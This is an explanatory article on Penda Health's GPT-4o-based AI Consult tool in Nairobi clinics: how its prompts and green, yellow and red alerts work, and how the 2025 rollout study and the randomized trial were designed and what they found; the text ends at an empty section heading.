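# AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: how the GPT-4o tool works and what the 2026 trial found

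## Penda Health, its clinical officers and the studies of AI Consult

AI Consult uses GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, runs it inside its electronic medical record software. In 2025 a randomized trial in 16 Penda clinics tested whether patients were less likely to have a treatment failure within 14 days if their clinician had the tool. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or coming to harm. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). About 2% of patients in each group had a treatment failure, with no statistically significant difference between the groups.

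### Clinical officers

The clinicians in the trial were clinical officers, not physicians. Clinical officers train for three years for a diploma, or four for a bachelor's degree, and then do a one-year internship, according to *The status and future of emergency care in the Republic of Kenya*. Kenyan doctors spend six years at university before a one-year internship. Clinical officers can still diagnose, prescribe and refer on their own authority. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a July 2026 news story about the trial, compared the job to a nurse practitioner's. Only about one in ten clinical officers has specialty training, and nearly two-thirds work in the private sector, according to *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems*.

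Kenya relies on clinical officers because it has few doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* gives Kenya's figure as 0.2 in 2013, the latest year then available. Family physicians, the doctors who specialize in primary care, are far scarcer. Linley (2024), in *Family Health Clinical Officers*, put their number at about 200 for a population of over 54 million, or one for every 270,000 people.

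A clinical officer with a puzzling patient often has nobody senior to ask. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses AI Consult, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, with all sorts of conditions and often no specialist for backup. That is probably busier than usual, since Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, counted 87,931 visits to Penda's clinics over 79 days in early 2025, or about three per clinic per hour around the clock. Their count includes people who came only for a lab test or medicine.

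The quality of care in Kenya has known gaps. In 2018 a World Bank survey team visited 3,098 health facilities across the country and tested 4,499 health workers on simulated patients (Wane and Chuma, 2021, *Service Delivery Indicators Health Survey 2018*). Adherence to clinical guidelines was 44%, no better than in 2012 (Nation, *Lack of medicines and basic equipment put lives at risk*). Four in five of the doctors, clinical officers and nurses could not correctly diagnose all four of the common test conditions: childhood pneumonia, severe dehydration from diarrhea, tuberculosis of the lungs and type 2 diabetes (Nation, *Inability of doctors to correctly tell apart common illnesses ‘worrying’*).

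There is little evidence that the officers' shorter training explains their errors. Nation's *Study puts Wajir first in accurate diagnosis* reported that doctors diagnosed correctly 76% of the time, clinical officers 74% and nurses 60%. Those rates cover a handful of common illnesses, and doctors may well do better on rarer ones, but the two-point gap between doctors and clinical officers suggests that working conditions cause many of the errors. Korom and colleagues point to patients who arrive late in their illness, crowded clinics and a shortage of diagnostic tests. The errors they list are missed second conditions, needless antibiotics and slow diagnosis. In an application to MIT's Solve program, Penda Health also blamed a commercial incentive, since small clinics with little money and an unsteady flow of patients earn more if they over-test and over-treat. Penda competes with such clinics,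 so it is not a neutral source, but the incentive it describes is real.

### Penda Health and its fixed rules

Penda opened in 2012 and calls itself a social enterprise. It has investors and charges for care, at a cost of $10 a visit according to the Solve application. By 2025 it had 16 clinics, more than 100 clinical officers and over 1,000 visits a day. The clinics are quite different from a rural public dispensary. They are open 24 hours, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and are mostly in low- and middle-income parts of the city. Insurance covered about 56% of the visits that Korom and colleagues studied, and patients paid cash for the rest.

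Penda was giving its clinicians automated advice well before it used AI. It introduced its cloud-based medical record, Easy Clinic, in 2017, and in 2019 and 2020 it added clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about the patient in the room. Oluoch, Katana and colleagues, who studied such a system elsewhere in Kenya, defined clinical decision support as a program that applies a set of rules to the data in electronic health records, which describes Penda's first system well.

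Penda Health compared the system to a two-column spreadsheet that matches each complaint or diagnosis with what the guidelines recommend for it. When a clinician entered a missed period, the system suggested a urine pregnancy test. When a clinician diagnosed a simple urinary infection, a pop-up recommended drugs suited to local patterns of antibiotic resistance. The clinician had to accept or reject every suggestion before closing the visit, and accepted suggestions went straight into the record as lab or pharmacy orders.

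For some illnesses, reminders were what the clinics needed. Guidelines for childhood diarrhea call for oral rehydration solution and zinc, both cheap, yet a 2013 study found that fewer than 40% of Kenyan children with diarrhea got the solution and fewer than 1% got zinc. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, used that example in a company article, *Bridging the implementation gap*, to explain what the reminders were for. Penda started with rules for 20 conditions. By the time of the article it had rules for more than 100, enough for about 60% of visits, and it later had more than 300.

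Korom and colleagues report that guideline adherence at Penda rose within 12 months from "the national baseline of 40% to over 90%". The 40% is a Ministry of Health estimate for the whole country. Penda's own figure, according to the Solve application, is the share of on-screen suggestions that its clinicians accepted. The two figures are therefore not a before-and-after measurement of the same clinics.

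Penda's other accounts also give lower numbers. Korom and Kiptinness (2023), in *MCBK 2022 Lightning Round Abstracts*, put adherence at 82%. *The Business Case* (2024), a case sheet that IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, compiled from Penda's own figures, reports 90% compliance with national guidelines in one place and, in another, that clinicians followed the recommendations "more than 75% of the time". Adherence very likely improved, because accepting a suggestion also placed the order and, according to the case sheet, Penda started near the national level. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

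A high acceptance rate could also hide bad care. The rules did not check the clinician's diagnosis, so an officer who mistook pneumonia for a cold and then accepted every suggestion for colds would have scored perfectly. Korom and colleagues found that the system worked very well for following specific guidelines, but that a significant gap remained in how officers took histories, reached diagnoses and managed patients. The rules also needed complaints and diagnoses in structured fields, so they could not use a clinician's free-text notes on what the patient said and what the examination showed. Someone had to write a rule for every situation in advance, and even with 300 conditions in the system, Penda estimated that about a tenth of its patients had something it did not cover.

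### From rules to a language model

A large language model, such as GPT-4o, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that writes answers to written instructions. Models of this kind power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Penda's staff write a standing set of instructions, called a prompt, which the software sends to the model with the notes from the visit. The model can read free-text notes, and it does not need a separate rule for each illness, so it can respond to conditions that nobody at Penda planned for. It can also comment on whether the patient's history supports the diagnosis, which the old rules could not do.

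Penda gave up some predictability in exchange. A rule that calls for a pregnancy test after a missed period does the same thing every time, and a doctor can check the full list of rules line by line. A language model writes a new answer each time, and some answers contain fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Agweyu and colleagues add that these models learn largely from text produced in rich countries, so their advice may be poorly suited to Kenyan diseases, drugs and note-taking habits. It took a trial, not just a reading of the prompt, to find out whether the trade was worth it for patients.

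### Trials, odds ratios and confidence intervals

The researchers randomly assigned Penda's clinical officers, rather than individual patients, so each officer was to work either with AI Consult or without it for the whole trial. If Penda had offered the tool to whoever wanted it, the keenest clinicians might have signed up first, and their patients might have done better even without it. Random assignment removes that bias and leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statistical methods can estimate how large those are likely to be.

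The main result is an odds ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients see clinicians without the tool and 20 of them have a treatment failure. The odds of failure are 20 to 980, or about 0.0204. Another 1,000 patients see clinicians with the tool and 15 have a failure, so the odds are 15 to 985, or about 0.0152. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool. When failures are this rare, an odds ratio of 0.75 means about a quarter fewer failures.

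But five fewer failures in 1,000 patients could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Here it runs from 0.38 to 1.47, so the tool might have cut the odds of failure by more than half or raised them by nearly half. Because the interval includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant. If the study were ten times larger, with 200 failures among 10,000 patients and 150 among another 10,000, the odds ratio would still be 0.75, but the interval would narrow to between 0.60 and 0.92 and the difference would be significant. A result that is not significant can therefore mean that a tool has no effect, or that the study had too few failures to detect one.

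The trial's odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which narrowly includes 1. The ratio was adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers.

### Two versions and four studies

Penda has used two versions of AI Consult. The first, from February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button, and in many visits the clinician didn't press it. The second, from January 2025, runs automatically as the clinician moves through the record and shows green, yellow or red.

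Two studies deal with the button version. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) tracked how often clinicians used it and interviewed staff about it in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. For the 2024 audit, reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review the advice it gave in 1,469 visits. The rollout study by Penda and OpenAI and the randomized trial both deal with the automatic version. Both papers on the older button version came out after the rollout study of the newer automatic one.

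| Period studied | Version | Study | Made public | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February to 1 October 2024 | AI Consult 1 (button) | Usage and interviews, Obong’o and colleagues | February 2026 | Did clinicians use it, and why or why not? |
| July to September 2024 | AI Consult 1 (button) | The 2024 audit, Agweyu and colleagues | March 2026, *Nature Health* | Was the advice sound and safe? |
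| 30 January to 18 April 2025 | AI Consult 2 (automatic) | The rollout study, Korom and colleagues | July 2025 | Did clinicians make fewer errors? Yes, according to physicians who read the records |
| 22 April to 16 July 2025 | AI Consult 2 (automatic) | The trial, Agweyu and colleagues | June 2026, *Nature Medicine* | Did fewer patients have a treatment failure? No significant difference |

The rollout study and the trial are the easiest of the studies to confuse. They took place in nearly the same clinics, the trial began four days after the rollout study ended, and both compared clinicians who had AI Consult 2 with colleagues who did not. But the rollout study's headline finding in 2025, that there were fewer errors, came from physicians grading clinicians' notes, while the trial's main result came from following up the patients. The two findings are compatible because a clinician can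 write a better treatment plan for someone who would have recovered anyway.

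## How a typed note becomes a green, yellow or red alert

The rollout study and the trial used almost the same software. In both, a clinical officer typed notes on the visit into Easy Clinic as usual, and AI Consult 2 sent the record so far to GPT-4o at set points. The model returned a color, a short reason and a suggested action. Korom and colleagues published the full prompts from the rollout, so anyone can check what the model received at each step.

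### Five fields and five checks

The software monitors five fields: the chief complaint (what brought the patient in), the clinical notes, the investigations (lab tests and scans), the diagnosis and the medications. When the clinician types in one of these fields and then clicks elsewhere, the software calls GPT-4o in the background, so the clinician can keep working.

Each call consists of two messages. The system message holds Penda's standing instructions for that field and is the same for every patient. The user message holds the patient's data. For the first check, it contains the patient's age, sex, vital signs and chief complaint, plus recorded facts such as pregnancy. The second check adds the clinician's notes, the third adds test results, and the fourth adds the diagnosis. The fifth check, on medications, adds medicines and referrals, so it is the only one that covers the whole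 visit.

If the clinician changes a field, the software runs that check again. Clinicians with the tool received 155,450 responses during the rollout, or between seven and eight per visit.

Every call starts a new conversation, so GPT-4o has no access to its earlier responses, or to the patient's previous visits unless the clinician mentions them in the notes. As a result, its advice can shift during a visit. A clinician complained in the rollout survey that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management". Some of those changes were probably justified, since a test result can overturn a reasonable first guess, but without access to its last answer, GPT-4o cannot explain why the new one is different.

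The software leaves out the patient's name, contact details and identity number. Free text is harder to clean, so Penda trains its clinicians to keep such details out of their notes. Its staff reviewed the notes for the rollout study and found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000. That review came after the visits, so a few identifiers may well have gone to OpenAI.

### What the prompts contain

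The five system messages share a layout. Each begins by giving the model the role of a decision support system inside a medical record in Kenya, advising clinical officers. It then defines green, yellow and red, lists some principles, specifies the output format, and gives a few examples of imaginary patients with the correct response written out. Developers call this few-shot prompting, in which the model imitates the pattern of the examples without being retrained.

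The examples give the best idea of where Penda drew its lines.

| Field | Example Penda marked yellow | Example Penda marked red |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint and vital signs | A four-year-old with abdominal pain and no arm measurement to check for malnutrition | A woman 34 weeks pregnant with a headache, blurred vision and a blood pressure of 170/110 |
| Clinical notes | Three days of lower abdominal pain, with nothing on urinary symptoms or periods | A four-year-old with a severe headache and a fever of 39°C, with no check for a stiff neck |
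| Investigations | A throat test for a pale patient with a sore throat, but no blood count | A stool test for severe chest pain that spreads to the left arm |
| Diagnosis | Appendicitis in a 16-year-old whose signs are mild and unconfirmed | A simple bladder infection, when fever and flank pain point to the kidney |
| Medications | Three days of amoxicillin for a five-year-old's mild pneumonia, with no advice on fluids or fever | Only paracetamol for a two-year-old with severe dehydration |

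The meaning of red varies between rows of the table. In the first check, it can mean the patient may be in danger, even if the clinician has done everything right. The pregnant woman in the table would get a red alert because of her blood pressure. The user message for that check contains no treatment or referral, so the check could stay red even after the clinician had sent her to hospital. In the other four checks, red normally means the clinician has left out something important or made a serious mistake. Counting every red alert as an error will therefore include some cases in which very sick patients received good care.

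The prompts also include a little of Penda's local knowledge. The treatment prompt gives fluid volumes for children under five at each level of dehydration and calls for zinc in all cases. It lists Kenya's first-choice antibiotics for urinary infections. For nearly everything else, Penda only gives a general instruction to follow Ministry of Health and World Health Organization guidance, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Penda did not fine-tune GPT-4o (train it further) on examples from its own clinics. The treatment prompt has no guideline text on meningitis, heart attacks or hypertensive emergencies, and one clinician asked for Kenyan guidelines on all three in the rollout survey.

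One line in the treatment prompt identifies Zefcolin as a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the older version, AI Consult 1, had misidentified it as an antibiotic, which is almost certainly why the line exists. This kind of fix is easy to add, but each line corrects only one brand name, and somebody has to notice the mistake first.

Long prompts can also contradict themselves. In the first check, Penda's definition of yellow includes a breathing complaint with no respiratory rate or oxygen reading. A few lines later, the same omission "triggers Red". A worked example of a child with a cough and no respiratory rate is also red, so GPT-4o probably returns red in most such cases. A programmer would have had to settle the conflict before Penda's older fixed rules could run. A language model produces an answer despite the conflict, and people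 have to test it to find out whether that answer is yellow or red.

### The model's settings and its reply

GPT-4o has to reply in JSON, a plain-text format with labeled slots that other software can read. Penda's slots hold the color, the reason and the action, and the prompts allow exactly one color per reply. The color determines what Easy Clinic shows on the screen.

Agweyu and colleagues report the trial's settings, the most important of which is a temperature of 0.1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

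Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a borderline visit has a 60% chance of yellow and a 40% chance of red. At 0.1, both numbers are raised to the tenth power and rescaled to add up to 100%, which lifts the chance of yellow to about 98%. The same note will then get the same color nearly every time. The color would still vary only when the chances are almost even, since odds of 51 to 49 become roughly 60 to 40. This consistency makes the tool easier to test and learn from, but not more accurate, because if GPT-4o gives the wrong color to a certain kind of case, it will do so repeatedly.

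In the trial, each reply was also capped at 1,024 tokens, or around 750 English words. A color, a reason and an action need far fewer, so the cap mainly prevents long replies that would delay the clinician. A third setting, top-p, can exclude unlikely tokens, but it was left at 1.0, which excludes none.

GPT-4o writes from left to right, and the color slot comes before the reason slot, so the model writes the color before any explanation. The reason still helps a clinician judge whether the alert makes sense, but writing it cannot change the color.

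It is not certain which release of GPT-4o the trial used. Agweyu and colleagues give it as May 2025, which cannot be right for the whole trial, because enrollment began on April 22. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), which announced the rollout results, says the rollout used the August 2024 release. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the trial protocol from a nonprofit that worked on the study, names no version. Penda may have switched to a newer release a few weeks into the trial, in which case the tool was slightly different for early patients than for later ones. Or "May 2025" may be a mistake for May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o.

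### What the clinician sees

Green appears as a check mark and needs no response. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can ignore or click to read the reason and the suggestion. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can close the pop-up and leave the prescription unchanged. Unlike Penda's older fixed rules, AI Consult 2 places no orders. However, clinicians can copy parts of its suggestions into their notes, according to Agweyu and colleagues. This saves typing, but it also means that a more detailed note does not always reflect a more thorough examination.

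The choice between yellow and red determines whether the clinician has to look at the advice. In Penda's example of possible appendicitis, the alert is yellow, so the clinician has to click a bell to see the advice to get an ultrasound or a surgeon's opinion, and may never do so. The treatment check could still produce a red alert, because its prompt treats a missing referral as red if the patient clearly needs one. But GPT-4o would have to classify the need as clear just after it rated the diagnosis as uncertain.

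### One visit, from complaint to prescription

Korom and colleagues print the record of a 17-month-old child with diarrhea, before and after an alert. They include only GPT-4o's response to the medications, so the colors for the first four checks below are inferred from the prompts, and the clinician may have seen different ones.

The child weighed 11.5 kg and had a temperature of 37.1°C, a pulse of 159 and a normal arm measurement. The clinician had not recorded blood pressure or respiratory rate. The prompt treats blood pressure as unnecessary under the age of 12, and respiratory rate matters mainly for breathing complaints. Green would be reasonable, but so would yellow, because the pulse is rather fast for a child of that age.

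According to the notes, a clinician had treated the child for vomiting the day before. The vomiting had stopped, but the child had passed several watery stools since the morning, with mucus but no blood. The child had no fever or sign of dehydration and was breastfeeding well. The notes are fairly complete, although "several" is vague. In another example from Korom and colleagues, GPT-4o returned yellow for a 10-month-old with loose stools because the notes lacked the frequency and amount. The clinician then added both.

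The clinician ordered a stool test, which suits the complaint, and the laboratory found no blood or parasites. The clinician then diagnosed gastroenteritis, an infection or inflammation of the gut, which fits everything so far. Both checks would probably be green.

For treatment, the clinician entered oral rehydration salts, zinc and five days of metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills certain gut parasites. GPT-4o returned red on the grounds that metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis when no parasite has been found. It recommended stopping the drug, continuing with fluids and zinc, and teaching the caregiver the signs of dehydration.

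Penda's prompt does not mention metronidazole. The closest instruction marks "unsafe or unnecessary medications" red and gives antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness as an example, but nobody had confirmed a virus in this child. GPT-4o had to connect the stool result, the diagnosis and the drug without a specific rule. It also had to judge which color to use, because the prompt makes drugs "of dubious value" yellow. A yellow alert would have put the same advice behind a bell, where a clinician could have missed it.

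The clinician removed the metronidazole. The final plan also included continued breastfeeding and 115 ml of rehydration solution after every loose stool. The treatment prompt recommends 10 ml per kilogram for a child who is not dehydrated, which is 115 ml for this child. The red response gave no volume, so the clinician may have already known the guideline.

### Why the button fell short

With AI Consult 1, clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four prompts to get any advice. The software sent the model everything in the visit's record except identifiers.

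The *comprehensive consult* returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, gaps in the history and treatment, usually with a short teaching point. Clinicians told Penda this was too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added the *summarised consult*, which returned a paragraph at most and became the favorite. The *management plan* gave the recommended treatment for the recorded diagnosis but, like the fixed rules, did not check whether that diagnosis was right. *How's my documentation?* rated the clinician's notes and suggested improvements.

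Clinicians used the button in about a fifth of visits over eight months in 2024. Pressing it meant breaking off from the patient, choosing a prompt and waiting. Obong'o and colleagues also blame overconfidence, because clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case seemed familiar. This is a serious flaw in a safety tool, because clinicians who are confidently wrong have no reason to press a button, while those who are unsure can look something up or ask a colleague.

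The prompt for checking notes shows the problem most clearly. Penda considered it important because all the other advice depended on the quality of the notes, yet clinicians chose it in only 248 of 75,519 interactions. It was not added until September, but even in that month it accounted for about 1% of use. AI Consult 2 checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician leaves the notes field.

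### Getting the timing right

Because the software decides when to call GPT-4o, its designers have to time the call late enough to avoid criticism of a half-finished note, but early enough for the clinician to see the feedback before acting.

Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy, because that seemed a natural break. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and taking it back was awkward. In the diarrhea case, the clinician would have had to tell a mother that her child no longer needed the medicine she was on her way to collect. After several attempts, Penda settled on running the check when the clinician leaves a field.

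Even that works only if the clinician types during the visit. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes afterwards, and their patients might have got their medicines before GPT-4o received the prescription. No software change could fix this, so Penda had to coach those clinicians to document as they went along, which Korom and colleagues describe as a major change for some of them.

The new trigger also created a bug. A clinician might be halfway through the clinical notes when a red pop-up appeared about the vital signs. Clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field, so the software sent the unfinished notes to GPT-4o. The missing details could produce another red pop-up, and closing that one could send the notes again. Penda's engineers found the loop in testing and changed the trigger to ignore clicks that acknowledge an alert.

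### Alert fatigue and the line between yellow and red

The loop was an extreme case of alert fatigue, a common problem with medical software. Clinicians who get too many unimportant alerts start to dismiss all of them, including the important ones. Each extra warning, even a correct one, uses up some of the attention that the next one will need.

Penda's first design had only red pop-ups. Testers found that it had no good way to show problems that were worth raising but did not justify an interruption, so Penda added the yellow bell. The first design also showed nothing when GPT-4o found no problem. Until Penda added the green check mark, clinicians could not tell whether there was no problem or the response had not arrived yet, and some waited for an alert that never came.

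Most of the remaining work was on the wording of the prompts. In early tests, GPT-4o too often returned red because the patient's history was incomplete. Korom and colleagues accept that the missing details were reasonable to want, but Penda's clinicians would have had to write far longer histories to meet that standard, so Penda relaxed it. The published prompt for clinical notes warns against returning red for a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. It also tells the model twice not to mark a note down for missing lab results, which usually do not exist at that stage.

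Penda was stricter about vital signs. It added examples to make sure that missing vital signs would trigger red, reasoning that a clinician cannot safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. It was also strict about second diagnoses. If a patient with a cough has a blood test that shows anemia, the prompt calls for red until the clinician adds the anemia, even if "bronchitis" is a good diagnosis for the cough.

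Other false alarms appeared only when clinicians used the tool with patients. According to OpenAI's announcement, some alerts flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda's clinics have no blood pressure cuffs for children, so clinicians could only dismiss these alerts. Penda also had to stop the model from recommending tests that its clinics could not do.

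Clinicians' ratings offer some evidence that these repairs helped. Clinicians could give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks of the rollout, and between 4% and 7% were negative each week after that. However, clinicians rated only about one response in eight, and those who disliked the tool may have stopped rating its responses.

While testing AI Consult 1, Penda's technology team found that too many instructions made the model's responses narrower and less useful. This limits how far the developers can reduce false alarms by adding lines to the prompt. Splitting the work among five prompts eases the problem, because the prompt for checking vital signs does not have to include the rules on urinary infections.

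### Speed before reasoning

When the rollout began, many clinicians found that responses came too late to be useful. Penda's tests had missed this because the delay grew as more clinicians used the tool at the same time. Staff discovered the delay by sitting in with clinicians at every clinic. Penda then rewrote parts of the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds, but clinicians were still asking for faster responses at the end of the rollout.

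Speed was also a reason to choose GPT-4o over a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which makes them better at hard medical questions but slower. Korom and colleagues say that the strongest candidates, including OpenAI's o3, were not yet available during the study. They also report that Penda found quick responses did more to encourage clinicians to use the tool than more sophisticated ones, which would have been a reason to choose a faster model even if o3 had been available.

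Speed matters most for the medication check, which is the only one that covers the whole visit and runs just before the patient leaves for the pharmacy. If a model took half a minute to flag that the child with diarrhea did not need metronidazole, the alert might arrive after the clinician had explained the prescription. Penda abandoned its first trigger because of the same problem. A delay would matter less for the earlier checks, since the clinician is still busy with the patient.

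Penda's choice was sensible, but it rests only on experience with slow responses, and Korom and colleagues report no test in which some clinicians had a fast model and others a slower, stronger one. Nobody knows, therefore, how many mistakes a reasoning model would have caught that GPT-4o missed. The trade-off may also be temporary, because AI Consult 2 is a set of prompts around a general-purpose model, which Penda can replace without rebuilding the tool. Penda would have to retest the thresholds, since another model might apply the same definition of red more strictly or more loosely.

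### Running the tool unseen

Penda also built a shadow mode, in which the software calls GPT-4o and stores the responses but shows the clinician nothing. During the rollout, the software ran in this mode for clinicians who did not have access, so Penda could compare the alerts one group saw with those the other group would have seen.

In shadow mode, where clinicians had no access to the model's responses, the first response was red in at least one category in 45% to 50% of visits, and this rate barely changed during the rollout. That is high for a color Penda had intended for safety-critical problems. Either serious gaps are very common in ordinary visits, or red was still too easy to trigger after tuning. Physicians' own ratings of the same visits are important for telling these explanations apart, because the count alone is consistent with both.

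Some of the stored warnings concerned real dangers, and it is uncomfortable that the clinicians never saw them. But those clinicians were working as they would have without the tool, and Penda needed such a group to measure what the alerts changed. For the trial, Agweyu and colleagues say only that AI Consult 2 was disabled for the control group.

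## How the rollout study and the randomized trial were set up

The rollout study and the trial used different methods to divide Penda's clinicians into groups and to judge how each group did.

### The rollout study

The rollout was both a quality-improvement project and a study. Penda gave AI Consult 2 to half of its clinicians. The study covered the 15 clinics in Nairobi County and left out the sixteenth, in Kiambu County, because the researchers had asked for approval only in Nairobi.

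The clinics serve different populations, so Penda divided the clinicians within each clinic into a group with the tool and a group without it. Korom and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to pairing the clinicians at each clinic and randomly picking one of each pair to get the tool. Some clinicians left Penda before the rollout began, which helps explain why 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not.

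The first month, from January 30 to February 28, was an induction period. Clinicians trained at the start, then used the tool as they liked while Penda fixed slow responses and false alarms. Seven weeks of active coaching followed, from March 1 to April 18. Penda recruited a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The main result comes from these seven weeks only.

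The study therefore tested the tool together with a campaign to get clinicians to use it, and no group received the coaching without the tool. Some of the coaching could have improved care on its own, since it included teaching sessions on real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert.

During those 11 weeks, 52,409 visits to Penda, about 60% of the total, were eligible. Most of the others were visits where clinicians write few notes, such as requests for a lab test or for medicine without a prescription. In 40,745 of the eligible visits, the patient had agreed to Penda's general consent form, which covers research, and the ethics committee required no further consent. The researchers then dropped 1,166 visits where the patient saw clinicians from both groups, usually because of a shift change. That left 39,579 visits, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without. The study's headline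 figure is 39,849, which is 270 too many and looks like a typing error.

To identify errors, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI selected the physicians, who came from many countries, including 29 from Kenya. They read visit records with the patients' names removed and scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from one to five. A score of one or two counted as a clinically meaningful error. The physicians knew that the visits took place in Kenya and what the clinics could offer, but they didn't know that the study was about an AI tool.

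Two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits, and one physician rated each of the rest. The paired physicians agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind should not favor either group, but it shows that whether a visit was judged to contain an error depended heavily on which physician rated it.

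A bigger problem is that the physicians rated written records rather than the care itself. A clinician who checks a child's neck for stiffness but forgets to write it down loses points. AI Consult 2 prompts clinicians to write such things down, so it could raise ratings without improving care. A physician who reads a record months later and thousands of miles away also can't examine the patient to check whether the diagnosis was right. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem at two Nigerian clinics by using on-site physicians and laboratory tests to judge care plans that health workers had made with and without a language model. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, called the rollout study's measure of diagnostic errors non-standard and warned that the reported reductions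 may be inflated.

The raters' instructions also overlapped with the tool's. On the rating form, physicians had to check whether the clinician had recorded a second condition. The form's example, anemia in a patient with a respiratory illness, is almost the same as the one in Penda's prompt for the diagnosis check. Clinicians who followed the tool were therefore partly following the raters' criteria. The check is reasonable because missing anemia is a real mistake, but the overlap would make the tool look better than it would under criteria written by people outside the project.

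Korom and colleagues also had some data on how patients fared, because Penda routinely phones patients eight days after a visit to ask if they feel better. Only about 39% of the patients in the study answered, so the researchers treated these results as exploratory.

### Why the trial randomized clinical officers

PATH (2025) announced the trial in March 2025, planning to recruit 9,000 patients and have results by the end of the year. Recruitment took 12 weeks, and *Nature Medicine* received the paper on December 16.

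All 16 clinics took part. Clinical officers could join if they were registered with Kenya's Clinical Officers Council, were seeing outpatients, and agreed to use the electronic record for every visit. Of the 103 who joined, 52 worked with AI Consult 2 and 51 without it.

The trial randomized officers rather than patients, which keeps most of what officers learn from the alerts inside one group. If patients had been randomized, the same officer would have had the tool for one patient and not for the next. An officer who had just read that a child with uncomplicated diarrhea does not need metronidazole would probably remember it for the next child, whichever group that child was in.

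The drawback of this design is that outcomes among the same officer's patients are not independent. Each officer contributed about 90 patients to the analysis, so one unusually careless officer could add several failures to a group. The statistical model accounts for this by letting the underlying failure rate vary by officer and clinic, but the trial still provides less information than one that randomized the same number of patients individually.

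The study statistician assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, with half of each block going to each group. This keeps the groups about the same size, and varying the block size makes the next assignment hard to guess. The method did not spread the groups evenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If patients at some clinics are sicker than at others, a simple comparison of the two groups could be misleading, so adjusting for clinic matters more here than it would have in the rollout study.

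Because the trial followed so soon after the rollout study, many of the same clinicians must have been in both. The statistician's blocks differ from Penda's pairs, so the trial's random assignment was presumably new. If so, roughly half of the control officers who had taken part in the rollout would already have used AI Consult 2 for up to 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool gradually set off fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests they were learning from it. Control officers may have brought some of that learning into the trial, making the groups more alike and any benefit harder to detect.

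Officers in the control group could also have picked up ideas from those in the AI group, since both worked in the same clinics. Agweyu and colleagues considered this risk small because officers see patients alone in separate rooms, and only officers in the AI group could open the tool with their own logins.

Unlike the rollout's second phase, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow the alerts. It therefore gives a better estimate of what would happen if a clinic simply switched the tool on, but a worse one of what the advice could achieve if clinicians always followed it.

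### Which patients took part

Research assistants approached patients before they saw an officer, checked whether they were eligible and asked for written consent. Parents or guardians consented for children, and children aged 12 and over also had to agree themselves. The trial included adults and children with new or acute problems. It excluded people who came for planned care, such as vaccinations or routine pregnancy checks, and people who could not give consent or did not want telephone calls.

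The trial also left out anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral on arrival. This was reasonable, because seeking consent could have delayed their care. But Penda wrote some of its clearest red examples for such patients, including the pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 170/110. Many of them would never have entered the trial, so it could not measure much of what the tool does in obvious emergencies, though officers would probably have recognized most of those without help. The trial could still include patients whose serious illness looked mild at first.

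Patients joined after the researchers had assigned the officers to groups. In such a trial, staff who know which officers have the tool may recruit different patients for each group, perhaps without meaning to, and patients may prefer a certain officer. The groups were very similar in age, sex and type of illness, which suggests that any such selection was small. For instance, 56% of patients in each group were female, and 18% were between one and four years old.

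### Who knew which group a patient was in

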